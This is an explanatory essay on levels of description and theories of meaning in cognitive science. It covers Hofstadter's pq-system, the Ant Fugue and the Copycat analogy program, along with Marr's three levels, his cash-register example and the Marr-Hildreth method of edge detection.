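# Levels of Description and Inferential Theories of Meaning in Cognitive Science

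## Symbols, rules, interpretations and levels

A level of description is a way of describing a system that captures some of its features and omits others. A scientist can describe the same brain as a cloud of particles, a network of cells, a device running a program, or the mind of someone who believes that it will rain. Words such as "meaning", "belief" and "about" seem to fit the last description but not the first. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree over how far down the levels such words apply, and over whether any limit comes from the brain itself or from the kinds of questions people ask about it.

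Inferential theories of meaning address the related question of why a symbol means what it does. A symbol is an item that a system handles according to its form and that may also stand for something. Words and numerals are symbols and, on many theories of the mind, so are some patterns of brain activity. Inferential theorists explain a symbol's meaning by the rules and inferences that connect it with other symbols. On their view, "and" means what it does because people infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" together with "it is wet". Their opponents explain meaning by the connections between symbols and things in the world.

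Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, discussed levels and meaning together in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which starts with tiny systems of marks and rules and works up to minds. David Marr, a British neuroscientist, set out the best-known scheme of levels for studying the mind and brain in *Vision* (1982).

### Form and meaning

The numeral "14" consists of two digits in a certain order, and it names a number. Syntax covers the shapes and arrangement of symbols, and semantics covers what they mean. *Mind, computational theories of* (Block and Rey, 1998) illustrates the relation between the two with addition, whose rules apply to decimal numerals that name numbers. A child who adds 27 and 15 in columns writes a 2 beneath the 7 and the 5, carries a 1, and writes a 4 in the next column. Each step depends only on which digits stand where. The result names the right number even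 if the child never thinks of forty-two things.

Computational theories of mind, which hold that the mind is a kind of computing system, extend this arrangement to thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a version in which the symbols in a thinker's head have both syntactic and semantic properties, but reasoning processes respond only to the syntax. This symbol manipulation is called "formal" because it makes no use of what the symbols mean.

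"Meaning" covers at least two things. One is reference, the thing or things in the world that a symbol picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) introduces reference by showing how it affects whether a sentence is true. "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, but replacing "Barack Obama" with "John McCain" makes it false. The obvious explanation is that the names stand for different men.

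Reference cannot be the whole of meaning, however, as an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine shows. If "cordate" means an animal with a heart, "renate" means an animal with kidneys, and exactly the same animals have both organs, then the two words have the same reference. But "all cordates are cordates" is trivial, while "all cordates are renates" makes a claim about biology. John may believe the trivial sentence and have no opinion about kidneys, so swapping one word for the other can turn a true report of his beliefs into a false one. Philosophers therefore say that words and sentences have a content as well as a reference. The content of a thought is what it is about together with how it represents that thing as being. It seems that symbols with the same content must have the same reference, but symbols with the same reference can differ in content, as "cordate" and "renate" do. A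 theory could therefore pair every word with its correct reference and still not explain content.

A sentence such as "She owns it" is neither true nor false until someone specifies who "she" is and what "it" is. Logicians call this missing information an interpretation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* calls an interpretation that makes the sentence true a model of it. More generally, an interpretation assigns things, properties or operations to the symbols of a system. One can write down a whole system of symbols and rules before giving it any interpretation, and Hofstadter did so to see how its symbols acquire meaning.

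### The pq-system

A formal system has an alphabet, some starting strings called axioms, and rules for producing new strings from old ones. The system's theorems are the axioms and every string the rules produce from them. Here "theorem" means only that the string has a derivation, not that it is true.

Hofstadter's pq-system has an alphabet of three marks: `p`, `q` and the hyphen. Its well-formed strings all have the same shape: a group of hyphens, then `p`, then a second group, then `q`, then a third group, with at least one hyphen in each. The axioms come from a schema, a pattern with infinitely many instances:

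`xp-qx-` is an axiom whenever `x` is a string of hyphens.

The letter `x` does not belong to the alphabet. It holds a place for hyphens, and both of its occurrences must receive the same number of them. There is one rule:

If `xpyqz` is a theorem, then `xpy-qz-` is a theorem, where `x`, `y` and `z` are strings of hyphens.

In other words, adding one hyphen to the second group of a theorem and one to the third produces another theorem. For example, replacing `x` with two hyphens gives the axiom `--p-q---`. Applying the rule once yields `--p--q----`, and applying it again yields `--p---q-----`.

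Counting hyphens is a quick way to test whether a well-formed string is a theorem. The string passes if its first two groups together have as many hyphens as its third. Every axiom passes, because its second group has one hyphen and its third has one more than its first. The rule adds one hyphen on each side of the `q`, which preserves the balance, so every theorem passes. Conversely, every string that passes is a theorem. If its groups have *m*, *n* and *m* + *n* hyphens, we can derive it by starting from the axiom whose first group has *m* hyphens and applying the rule *n* − 1 times. Hence `---p----q-------` is a theorem, since 3 and 4 make 7, and `---p-----q-------` is not.

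Most people who meet the system soon see that the test amounts to checking addition. If each group of hyphens stands for the number of hyphens in it, `p` means "plus" and `q` means "equals", then every theorem expresses a true addition, and every true addition of two positive whole numbers has its theorem. Course notes from Loyola Marymount University stress that the correspondence runs in both directions and call it an isomorphism, a mapping between two structures in which corresponding parts play corresponding roles.

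Reading the strings as sums does not change the rules. The string `---p-p--q------` looks like 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, which is true. But Loyola Marymount University's notes point out that it is not a theorem, "even if you want it to be", because no derivation produces a string with two `p`s. Hofstadter calls this kind of meaning passive. People may use it to read the theorems but not to add new ones.

The addition reading has a rival. Read `p` as "equals" and `q` as "taken from", and keep the hyphen groups as numbers. The theorems come out true again:

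| Theorem | How it arises | `p` "plus", `q` "equals" | `p` "equals", `q` "taken from" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--p-q---` | axiom | 2 plus 1 equals 3 | 2 equals 1 taken from 3 |
| `--p--q----` | rule | 2 plus 2 equals 4 | 2 equals 2 taken from 4 |
| `--p---q-----` | rule | 2 plus 3 equals 5 | 2 equals 3 taken from 5 |

Every string, not just the three examples, has the same truth value on the addition and subtraction readings, because *m* + *n* = *k* holds exactly when *m* = *k* − *n*. Yet `p` stands for an operation on the addition reading and for a relation on the subtraction reading. Hofstadter thinks it is pointless to ask which reading gives the real meaning of the string. Additions and subtractions are isomorphic to each other, so a system that is isomorphic to one is isomorphic to both.

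Some readings are still better than others. Hofstadter also considers reading `p` as "horse", `q` as "happy" and the hyphen as "apple". This is an interpretation only in the sense that it assigns something to each mark. The theorems become nonsense and differ in no interesting way from the non-theorems. The pattern of theorems thus rules out many readings without singling one out, which should matter to both supporters and critics of inferential theories.

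A change in the rules can also force a change in the reading. Suppose the pq-system gains a second axiom schema, `xp-qx`. Now `--p-q--` is a theorem, and so, by the old rule, is `--p--q---`. If `q` is read as "equals", these theorems are the false statements 2 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 3. If `q` is read as "is greater than or equal to", all the theorems are true. The system is consistent under that interpretation but not complete, because completeness requires a theorem for every truth that its strings can express. For instance, 2 + 9 is at least 1, but the system has no matching theorem. Reading `q` as "equals or exceeds by 1" makes the system both consistent and complete. The best reading of `q` changed because the set of strings that one could derive with it changed, although the mark kept its shape and nobody connected it to anything new in the world. Inferential theorists think that something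 similar is true of words and thoughts.

Isomorphisms also turn up well away from formal systems. The philosophers Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, describe a network in the brainstem, the neural integrator, that helps to hold and move the eyes. It receives signals that encode how fast the eye is to move and sends out signals that encode where the eye is to point. In the eye itself, the distance between two successive positions is the integral of velocity over time:

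position at *t*₂ − position at *t*₁ = ∫ velocity d*t*, taken from *t*₁ to *t*₂.

The network integrates its inputs, so an operation among neural signals mirrors the relation between an eye's velocity and its position. A network that factorised its inputs would send the eyes to the wrong place. Bechtel and Shagrir add that in real nervous systems the match is partial and highly idealised. The pq-system fits addition exactly, which is one way it is simpler than a real nervous system.

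### Levels of organisation and levels of analysis

The integrator is both a group of cells and a device that computes something. It is natural to place these two descriptions at different levels, but "level" has two senses in this literature, and Bechtel and Shagrir begin by distinguishing them.

Levels of organisation form a hierarchy of parts and wholes. A bicycle is at a higher level than its wheels, and a wheel is at a higher level than its spokes. The same is true of activities, so the bicycle's movement along the road is at a higher level than the turning of a wheel. Going down a level means turning to a different and smaller thing. In the brain, networks are at a higher level than the neurons that form them.

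Levels of analysis are different kinds of questions about the same system. Richard Cooper and David Peebles, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, give the example of a shopper choosing a breakfast cereal. An investigator may ask what the shopper is doing and why, and answer that the shopper is selecting from a set of options based on costs and benefits. The investigator may also ask how the shopper does this, and describe the processes that generate and evaluate options. Finally, the investigator may ask about the machinery, and describe the neural circuits that turn sensory input into a response.

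The two classifications are largely independent. The three questions about the shopper also apply to the integrator, which is far smaller. It integrates velocities because eye position depends on them in that way, it follows some procedure to do so, and particular cells in the brainstem carry out that procedure. The classifications overlap in one place, because an answer about machinery names parts. Partly for that reason, some philosophers of neuroscience resist any strict division into levels of analysis. Cooper and Peebles report that these "mechanists" see the supposed levels as different simplifications of a single model of how organised parts produce a capacity.

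Cognitive scientists have not settled on one usage of "level". Kersten, West and Brook, in *Leveling the Field*, compare four influential schemes by asking whether the levels belong to the world or to the inquiry. They place Marr's levels at the inquiry end. At the other end they put Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, for whom a level is "a property of nature". In his scheme, small components form larger ones that work more slowly, so the time a task takes indicates the level at which it happens. Bechtel's scheme comes in between. He treats the parts of a mechanism as real, but which parts share a level depends on the mechanism under study, and no single set of levels applies to all of nature. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, also in between, ties levels to vocabularies. He holds that a new level is needed when one vocabulary cannot express a regularity that another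 can.

Pylyshyn calls the levels "semantic", "symbolic" and "biological". McClamrock (1991) notes in *Marr's Three Levels* that many writers treat this scheme and Marr's as the same, and that some psychology textbooks speak of content, form and medium instead. McClamrock finds the scheme promising but misleading. The labels make it easy to settle by definition where content belongs. If the top level is defined as the level of content, then it is trivially true that content belongs there, and we learn nothing about brains from saying so.

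The ambiguity matters most for the claim that meaning exists only at a high level. If levels are levels of organisation, the claim is that small parts have no meaning but large assemblies of them do. Hofstadter's ant colony, in which no single ant understands anything, illustrates this kind of claim. If levels are levels of analysis, the claim is that meaning is part of the answer to some questions about a system but not others, whatever the system's size. Marr's cash register belongs to that discussion. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

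### Two questions

**Which descriptions of a system may mention meaning?** A full account of how the pq-system generates its theorems need not mention numbers. Theorists disagree about whether a description of the brain as a computer can likewise leave out meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* says that one of the main tasks for computational theorists is to explain how computational descriptions relate both to descriptions of neurons and to descriptions that cite what mental states represent. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, sets out two current answers. On semantic accounts, what a computational state represents is part of what makes it the state it is, so a system without representations computes nothing, and anyone who calls the brain a computer already credits it with meaning. Mechanistic accounts require only parts organised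 to manipulate physical properties, such as the rate and timing of nerve impulses, according to a step-by-step procedure. A theorist who accepts a mechanistic account can therefore describe the computation first and address meaning later, or at another level.

**What gives a symbol its meaning is a separate question from what the symbol means.** The philosopher David Lewis warned in 1970 that "only confusion comes" of mixing the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of theories of meaning illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies table manners in a distant community. The anthropologist can record which acts count as rude, but explaining what about these people makes that code apply to them, and not some other, is a further task. Similarly, "`p` means plus" states a meaning but doesn't explain its source. The source might be the axioms and the rule, which fix what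 one can derive with `p`. It might be the reader, since Hofstadter holds that meaning arises when someone perceives the isomorphism between theorems and sums. Or marks on paper might get their meaning only from people whose own thoughts already connect with things they can count.

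## Hofstadter's view that meaning appears only at the level of active symbols

The theorems of the pq-system mean additions to a reader who notices the match between strings and sums. Thoughts cannot get their meaning in quite this way, because if a pattern in the brain meant something only because an inner reader interpreted it, that reader's own thoughts would need an interpreter too. Hofstadter's solution in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* is the active symbol, which works without a reader. An active symbol is a large pattern of activity made up of small, meaningless parts, and active symbols can trigger one another.

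### Chunking and the missing number

Hofstadter's view builds on his chapter on levels of description, whose main idea is chunking, which means treating many small items as one larger item. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters did far better than novices because they took in familiar formations rather than single pieces. When masters went wrong, they often put a whole group of pieces in the wrong place, which left the strategic situation much as it was. They lost their advantage when the pieces were placed randomly.

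A chunked description is shorter than a detailed one but leaves out information. The pressure and temperature of a gas summarise the motion of a vast number of molecules without specifying the path of any one of them. Predictions of people's behaviour from their moods and habits are even less precise, since they can usually identify only a range of likely actions.

Some facts about a system have no location at the lower level. Two systems programmers once told Hofstadter that their computer could serve about thirty-five users comfortably, but slowed down so badly with more that one might as well go home. Hofstadter joked that they should find where the operating system stored the number 35 and change it to 60. There was no such place, because the limit came from the organisation of the system as a whole. Similarly, a sprinter who runs 100 yards in 9.3 seconds has no "9.3" written anywhere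 in the body. Hofstadter calls such facts epiphenomena, meaning only that nobody put the number there. Philosophers often use the word for things that have no effects, but the limit on users did have effects, such as making people go home.

The example makes it plausible that a brain could contain beliefs that no search through its neurons would find written down. It does not explain meaning, because the 35-user limit isn't about anything. Many properties belong only to wholes, and Hofstadter still has to say which kind of organisation produces symbols.

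### From ants to symbols

Hofstadter presents this view in "Ant Fugue", a comic dialogue between Achilles, the Tortoise, the Crab and the Anteater. The Anteater is friends with an ant colony called Aunt Hillary. To converse with her, the Anteater draws lines in the damp ground with a stick, the ants shift their own trails, and the Anteater reads the new pattern as a reply. No ant knows that a conversation is going on, and although the colony enjoys the Anteater's visits, the ants themselves are terrified.

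Single ants are the lowest level of the colony. They wander about, touch one another and follow scents. They belong to castes with different specialities, and the colony's caste distribution is how those castes are spread through it. A few ants that come across a task may soon drift apart, but if their number passes a threshold, they attract others and form a team. Teams can combine into larger teams, so several levels lie between the ant and the colony.

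The lowest-level teams are signals, which carry ants to places that need them. As a signal moves, its members exchange scents and touches with the ants they pass, and these contacts convey local needs such as nursing or nest-building. The signal holds together until it reaches a place where its members can help, then breaks up and leaves them to work. None of this takes planning. A typical ant simply walks until it feels like stopping, and its companions usually feel the same.

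Symbols are teams at a much higher level, and their components include signals. The caste distribution determines which symbols can become active, and an active symbol can trigger others. The Crab compares the colony to a brain, with neurons in place of ants and the brain state in place of the caste distribution. The brain state includes the connections between neurons and the threshold at which each one fires.

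Listing every ant's position, age and caste would describe the state of the colony but give almost no insight into why it was in that state. A high-level description would instead specify which combinations of symbols trigger which others, and under what conditions. Achilles finds it strange that the more illuminating description leaves out the ants. The Anteater replies that ants are dispensable from a high-level point of view, since a brain works without any.

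The dialogue also tells of an earlier colony on the same site, Johant Sebastiant Fermant, a mathematician who dabbled in music. A flood destroyed its organisation, but the ants survived by clinging to whatever floated. They later regrouped as Aunt Hillary, who has nothing in common with Fermant. The same ants can therefore make up different symbols, or none, but the symbols can't change without a change in where some ants are and what they are doing. So a list of the ants that left out their arrangement would not reveal which symbols a colony has.

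### Letters, words and *The Pickwick Papers*

The Anteater says that symbols have meaning and signals do not, and compares symbols to words and signals to letters. The Crab illustrates this with a game in which Achilles must assign an idea to each letter of the alphabet so that the whole of Dickens's *The Pickwick Papers* makes sense when read letter by letter. At every "the", Achilles would have to think of the *t*-idea, the *h*-idea and the *e*-idea, and each letter would have to bring to mind the same idea in every other word. Achilles sees that this would be a tedious nightmare, whatever the ideas were. The Crab concludes that words map naturally onto parts of the world but single letters do not, so someone describing the novel would talk about its plot and characters and never mention letters.

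Size does not determine whether something has meaning, since "I" and "a" are both letters and words. They have meaning when they work as words, but not when they help to spell "air". The comparison between letters and signals is also less exact than the Anteater suggests. A signal breaks up beside hungry larvae because that spot lacks nurses, so a theorist who traces content to reliable correlation could say that its breaking up indicates a shortage of nurses. Letters do not indicate anything in this way. If signals have no meaning at all, the reason must be something other than a lack of connection with their surroundings.

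Words and letters are passive symbols that need an active system to process them, whereas the signals and symbols in an ant colony move and act. According to the Anteater, the meaning that people attribute to a printed word derives from the corresponding active symbols in their brains. "Rain" on a page means rain because it can activate a reader's symbol for rain. Active symbols in brains therefore explain the meaning of written words, and a theory of meaning that starts with written language starts with a derived form of meaning.

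Hofstadter also applies "active" and "passive" to meanings. This distinction is separate from the one between active and passive symbols, so a printed word can have an active meaning even though it is a passive symbol. Meaning in a natural language is active, unlike the passive meanings of `p` and `q`. Someone who learns what "rain" means can produce new sentences about rain, so the meaning helps determine which strings people produce.

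### Triggering and mirroring

Achilles asks what gives an active symbol its meaning, when a signal is also a valid entity but has none. The Anteater answers that meaning has to do with how symbols can trigger other symbols. This is close to an inferential theory of meaning, but triggering is a looser relation than inference. A thought of salt may trigger a thought of pepper, although facts about salt don't imply anything about pepper.

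The Pickwick game suggests instead that words have meaning because they map naturally onto parts of the world. This mapping is an isomorphism, like the one in the pq-system, and Hofstadter treats isomorphism as the source of meaning throughout the book. In a brain, the pattern in which symbols trigger one another is one side of the mapping. If a person's symbol for thunder tends to trigger their symbol for rain, that pattern mirrors the weather, in which thunder tends to come with rain. A brain with many thousands of such symbols would contain a rough working model of its surroundings.

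The two answers fit together because triggering supplies the structure that the isomorphism relates to the world. Triggering also explains why signals lack meaning even though they respond to local needs. Signals carry ants around, but they don't trigger one another in patterns that match how things outside the colony are related. Symbols differ from one another for the same reason, since the symbols for thunder and rain differ in what triggers them and in what they trigger.

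Hofstadter's theory is weaker at explaining how the mapping makes the pattern about weather rather than something else. A single pattern may be isomorphic to many things, and Hofstadter allowed that the pq-system has two equally good readings. Such ambiguity is harder to accept for thoughts than for marks on paper, because a person who wonders whether it will rain seems to be thinking about rain rather than some other process with the same structure.

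Another chapter of the book offers a way to rank readings, proposing that an object has a meaning to the extent that it acts on intelligence in a predictable way. Any sufficiently intelligent beings who found a gramophone record might work out that it encodes sounds, so the music would be in the record and not merely in the minds of its makers. The proposal works well for records and inscriptions, but it cannot explain the meaning of active symbols because it presupposes intelligence, which active symbols are meant to explain.

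### The view from evolution

In the dialogue, the Crab tests the idea that colonies have meaning by asking what would happen if the caste distribution were random. The Anteater answers that signals would still form and disband, but the colony would not last long. The Crab takes this as proof that colonies survive because their caste distribution has meaning, which belongs to the whole colony and is invisible at lower levels. An account that ignores this meaning cannot explain why the colony survives.

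The Anteater finds this too narrow. In a film of the whole evolution of ant colonies, running a billion times faster than life, the mechanisms that guide signals would appear as natural responses to outside pressures, just as bubbles are a natural response of water to heat. Nobody thinks that bubbles have meaning or purpose, and the Anteater says that on this time scale one can see the colony as having neither. When Achilles points out that the Anteater claims to talk with Aunt Hillary, the Anteater sees no inconsistency, because such an enormous time scale is hard to keep in mind and the language of meaning returns as soon as one looks at the here and now. The Anteater says the same of brains, including the Anteater's own.

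The Crab has the better argument about explanation. Natural selection preserved certain caste distributions because they suited the colonies' needs, so the evolutionary explanation relies on the fit that the Crab calls meaning. Bubbles, by contrast, don't persist because they suit a need. But this is a weak sense of meaning. A runner's heart rate also suits the body's needs, and few people would say that it is about running. The Crab has shown that the colony's organisation has a function, but not that the colony thinks about anything.

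The exchange also makes it unclear what kind of level Hofstadter has in mind. Ants, signals and symbols are levels of organisation because they form a hierarchy of parts and wholes. Yet the Anteater removes meaning from the description of the colony without moving to smaller parts. He only changes the question, from what the colony is doing now to how it came to be that way. If he is right, a system needs more than symbols at the top level to have meaning, because someone must also be asking a question to which meanings are part of the answer. Hofstadter leaves the disagreement unresolved.

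### Subcognition

Hofstadter (1982), in *Artificial Intelligence: Subcognition as Computation*, used the ant colony to argue against the leading theory in artificial intelligence at the time, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. They used "symbol" to mean a physical pattern that can designate something and that a program can copy, compare and combine with others. They argued that any system capable of general intelligence must work this way, and that a large enough system of this kind could be organised to be intelligent.

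Hofstadter called the symbols in traditional AI programs passive because they stay in memory until the program does something with them. He denied that the brain manipulates symbols. In his view, it is the medium in which symbols trigger one another, with no separate manipulator. He thought computation resembled only subcognition, the many small, fast events beneath the level of thoughts. Simon had said that everything of interest in cognition happens above a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise one's mother. Hofstadter replied that everything of interest happens below it, because a theory of thought ought to explain how one recognises one's mother.

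Both sides accepted that a computer might think, but they disagreed about whether the rules operate on the same items that have meaning. Newell and Simon held that they do. In their account, a program applies its rules to the symbol for a chess piece, and that symbol stands for the piece. Hofstadter held that the rules apply to meaningless items, and that meaningful ones emerge from large numbers of these. If so, a logical rule might describe a person's thoughts accurately even though nothing in the brain follows it, just as "35" described the computer without being written in it. In a passage quoted in *The man who would teach machines to think*, Hofstadter wrote that artificial intelligence had to be "stood on its head" and built from the bottom up.

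Newell and Simon could answer that any program for subcognition is itself a set of symbols that a computer manipulates. This is true, but those symbols stand for things like the strength of a link or the next job in a queue. Hofstadter's point is about the program's concepts, which would not be among them.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, extended the criticism to the data that programs receive. They argued that much of traditional artificial intelligence began with representations that programmers had coded by hand, and so skipped the process by which people organise a chaotic scene into something they can think about. One of their examples is BACON, a scientific discovery program that Simon helped develop. Given a table of planets' distances from the sun and the lengths of their years, BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law,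 which relates the two. Chalmers and colleagues think that much of Kepler's achievement was seeing that these were the quantities to compare.

### Copycat

Hofstadter (1984), in *The Copycat Project*, planned a bottom-up program for solving analogies that would rely on the "statistically emergent properties" of many small pieces of code, called codelets, which interact partly at random. Hofstadter and Mitchell (2012), in *The Copycat Project*, describe the resulting program and call its concepts "statistically emergent active symbols". They place the program at a "subcognitive but superneural" level, below thoughts but above nerve cells.

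Copycat's problems concern short strings of letters. In one of them, `aabc` changes to `aabd`, and the task is to change `ijkk` in the same way. Most people say that the rightmost letter of `aabc` gave way to its successor in the alphabet. They differ over how to carry that rule across:

| Answer | What happens to `ijkk` | Concepts that change in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| `ijkl` | the last letter moves one step forward | none |
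| `ijll` | both `k`s move one step forward | "letter" becomes "group" |
| `jjkk` | the first letter moves one step forward | "rightmost" becomes "leftmost" |
| `hjkk` | the first letter moves one step back | "rightmost" becomes "leftmost", "successor" becomes "predecessor" |

Hofstadter and Mitchell report that `ijkl` strikes most people as crude because it ignores the doubled `k`. Many are happy with `ijll`. Others notice that `aabc` also has a doubled letter, at the opposite end. If `aa` corresponds to `kk`, then `c` corresponds to `i`, and it becomes natural to read `ijkk` backwards. People who deliberately take both doubled letters into account most often answer `hjkk`.

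The program has three main parts. One is the Slipnet, a network of about sixty concepts, among them the letters, "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Each concept has a level of activation that reflects its current relevance, spreads to its neighbours and fades with time. The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one can replace the other, a change called a slippage. Link lengths vary during a run because many links are labelled with concepts from the network. For example, "opposite" labels both the link between "left" and "right" and the link between "successor" and "predecessor", and both links shrink when "opposite" becomes active.

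The Workspace holds the strings and everything the program builds on them. At the start it records only what each letter is and which letters are at the ends of their strings. The Coderack holds the codelets that are waiting to run, and the program picks among them by chance. Some codelets look for relations between neighbouring letters, others join letters into groups, and others build bridges between items in different strings that seem to play the same role. Incompatible structures compete, and a strong new one can displace an older one.

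A run that ends in `hjkk` might go as follows. Codelets soon link the two `k`s, since the program detects sameness faster than alphabetical order, and then group them. They do the same with the two `a`s. Another codelet proposes a bridge between `aa` and `kk`. Both are groups of two identical letters, which favours the bridge, but one is leftmost and the other rightmost, so the bridge requires a slippage between those concepts. If the program builds it, the activation of "opposite" rises sharply. Hofstadter and Mitchell gave "opposite" a high value for conceptual depth, a measure of how abstract a concept is and how far it is from direct perception. The activation of deep concepts fades slowly, so "opposite" stays active and keeps the link between "successor" and "predecessor" short, which makes a slippage between them likely. With both slippages, the rule "replace the rightmost letter by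 its successor" becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and `i` changes to `h`.

On another run, codelets may happen to build a bridge between `c` and `kk` first. "Letter" then slips to "group", and the answer is `ijll`. In the simpler problem of changing `ijk` as `abc` changes to `abd`, there are no doubled letters to activate "opposite", so `hjk` would be a bizarre answer.

A variable called temperature controls how random these choices are. It starts high, when the Workspace contains little structure, and the program tries many possibilities almost at random. As the structures come to fit together, the temperature falls and the program increasingly favours the most promising options. The final temperature is also a rough measure of the answer's coherence, with lower values indicating a more coherent answer.

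Because Copycat involves randomness, one has to run it many times to learn how it treats a problem. In ten runs of a later Python version, the task was to change `ppqqrr` as `abc` changes to `abd`. The program answered `ppqqss` six times, with an average final temperature of 23.4, and `ppqqrs` four times, with an average of 37.3. The first answer changes the pair of `r`s as a group and the second changes only the last letter, much like `ijll` and `ijkl`. Ten runs are too few to establish the proportions, but they illustrate that the same program can produce both a flexible answer and a literal one, with a lower average final temperature for the flexible one.

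Copycat gives Hofstadter a working example of thought-like behaviour that is not programmed into any single part. No codelet contains the instruction to read a string backwards when its doubled letter is at the other end. Copycat is weaker evidence about where concepts come from, because its designers chose the sixty concepts, named them and assigned their depths, and the program starts every run in the same state, having learned nothing from the last one. Unlike BACON with its table of planets, Copycat builds its own representation of each string, but it does so from ready-made concepts.

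The program also helps with the question of whether triggering or mirroring gives a symbol its meaning. Hofstadter and Mitchell intend "successor" to stand in for relations such as "parent of", "friend of" and "employed by", and a run of letters such as `abc` to stand in for a family or a workplace. Because the pattern of activity among Copycat's concepts is supposed to fit all of these, it cannot be what makes "successor" a concept about the alphabet in particular. Codelets seem to provide the connection to the alphabet, because they activate "successor" when they find letters such as `i` and `j` side by side.

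Even with that connection, the program can be read in more than one way. The designers gave it no preference for forward over backward alphabetical order, or for the beginning of the alphabet over the end. One could therefore read every `a` in the program as *z*, every `b` as *y* and so on, and swap "successor" with "predecessor" and "alphabetic-first" with "alphabetic-last". The relations among the concepts and the way codelets respond to the strings would apparently stay the same. The people who type in the letters and read the answers rule out the reversed reading, because to them `a` is the first letter of the alphabet.

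## Marr's three levels and the place of content in them

Hofstadter arrives at meaning by moving from the small parts of a system to large ones, whereas Marr's levels are three kinds of question about the same device. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) gives the example of a computer running a fast Fourier transform, a standard operation on signals. The transistors carry out the operation, but studying them is a hopeless way to understand it. If meaning belongs to only some of Marr's levels, that is because only some questions about a device cannot be answered without mentioning meaning.

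### The cash register

At the computational level, an investigator asks what a device does and why. Marr explains this with a supermarket cash register. The register adds, which means that it takes two numbers and produces a third, such as 7 from 3 and 4. The laws of addition are the same whether people write the numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals. To explain why the register adds prices rather than multiplying them, Marr lists four things that shoppers expect of a bill:

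- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying the something.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Dividing the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect the total.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Multiplication fails the first condition, since combining a $5 item with nothing would give a bill of 5 × 0 = $0. The four conditions don't quite define addition, although Marr says they do. A shop that combined prices *a* and *b* into the cube root of *a*³ + *b*³ would satisfy all four, and would charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. For prices in whole cents, we can rule out such shops by also requiring that adding a one-cent item always raises the bill by one cent. This correction doesn't undermine Marr's method, which is to use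 the demands of a device's task to work out which function it should compute, without looking inside the device.

At the algorithmic level, the investigator asks how the device carries out the computation. The answer specifies a representation for the inputs and outputs and an algorithm for getting from one to the other. Marr defines a representation as a formal scheme for making certain information explicit, together with rules for applying it. For example, the decimal numeral 37 makes explicit that the number is three tens and seven ones, while the binary numeral 100101 makes explicit that it is 32 + 4 + 1. A power of ten is therefore easy to spot in decimal but not in binary, and the reverse is true of a power of two.

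Several algorithms can also use the same representation. To add 5 to 37 in decimal, a cash register could add column by column and carry, or it could start at 37 and count up five times. Both algorithms compute the same function, but counting is very slow for large numbers.

The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. McClamrock notes that a register's digits can be built as positions of a metal wheel with ten notches or as electrical states of a circuit. A child who adds in columns may be using the same algorithm as either machine.

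The levels constrain one another only loosely, so some phenomena need an explanation at one level more than at the others. Marr attributes the afterimage of a light bulb mainly to the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation for the flipping must be a network of neurons with two stable states, but Marr thinks few people would accept an account that left out the drawing's two three-dimensional interpretations.

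### Finding edges

Marr studied vision, which he described as deriving reliable information about the world from images. An image here is an array of light intensities, one for each point. An early step is to find where the intensity changes sharply, because such changes often occur at the boundaries of objects. *Theory of Edge Detection* (Marr and Hildreth, 1980) proposed blurring the image, taking the second derivative (the rate at which the rate of change itself changes), and marking the places where the result passes through zero.

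A row of eight points illustrates the method. The brightness jumps from 10 to 20 between the fourth point and the fifth. Blurring replaces each value with a weighted average of the five values centred on it, with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The last line of the table gives the second difference, the equivalent of a second derivative for separate points. It is the sum of the blurred values on either side of a point, minus twice the blurred value at the point.

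| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After blurring | 10 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Second difference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The second difference changes from positive to negative between points 4 and 5, exactly where the brightness jumped. Marr calls such a place a zero-crossing. For a whole image, the formula is

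∇²*G* ∗ *I*.

Here *I* is the image and *G* is a Gaussian, the bell-shaped pattern of weights that does the blurring. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which means applying the weights around every point in turn. The Laplacian, ∇², adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. Blurring and differentiation combine into a single filter, whose value at distance *r* from its centre is

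∇²*G*(*r*) = −(1/πσ⁴)(1 − *r*²/2σ²) exp(−*r*²/2σ²),

where σ sets the width of the blur.

Natural images contain both fine and coarse changes, and no single filter handles them all well. Marr and Hildreth therefore wanted filters that each respond to a limited range of scales and draw only on a small region of the image. These two requirements conflict, and the formula uses a Gaussian because it gives the best compromise between them. It uses the Laplacian because the Laplacian treats all orientations alike, so one filter can replace a set of filters pointing in different directions.

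A zero-crossing is a feature of the image, whereas an edge is in the world. "We have no right to call these edges", Marr wrote, unless we can say what gives us the right. His justification starts from the causes of sharp changes in an image, which are changes in lighting, in a surface's distance or orientation, and in how much light it reflects. These changes take the form of creases, scratches, shadows and contours, each in a definite place. So if filters of several neighbouring sizes all produce a zero-crossing at the same place and orientation, the theorist may conclude that the zero-crossings have a single physical cause. The conclusion can be wrong, for instance when a shadow falls exactly along a change in a surface's colour.

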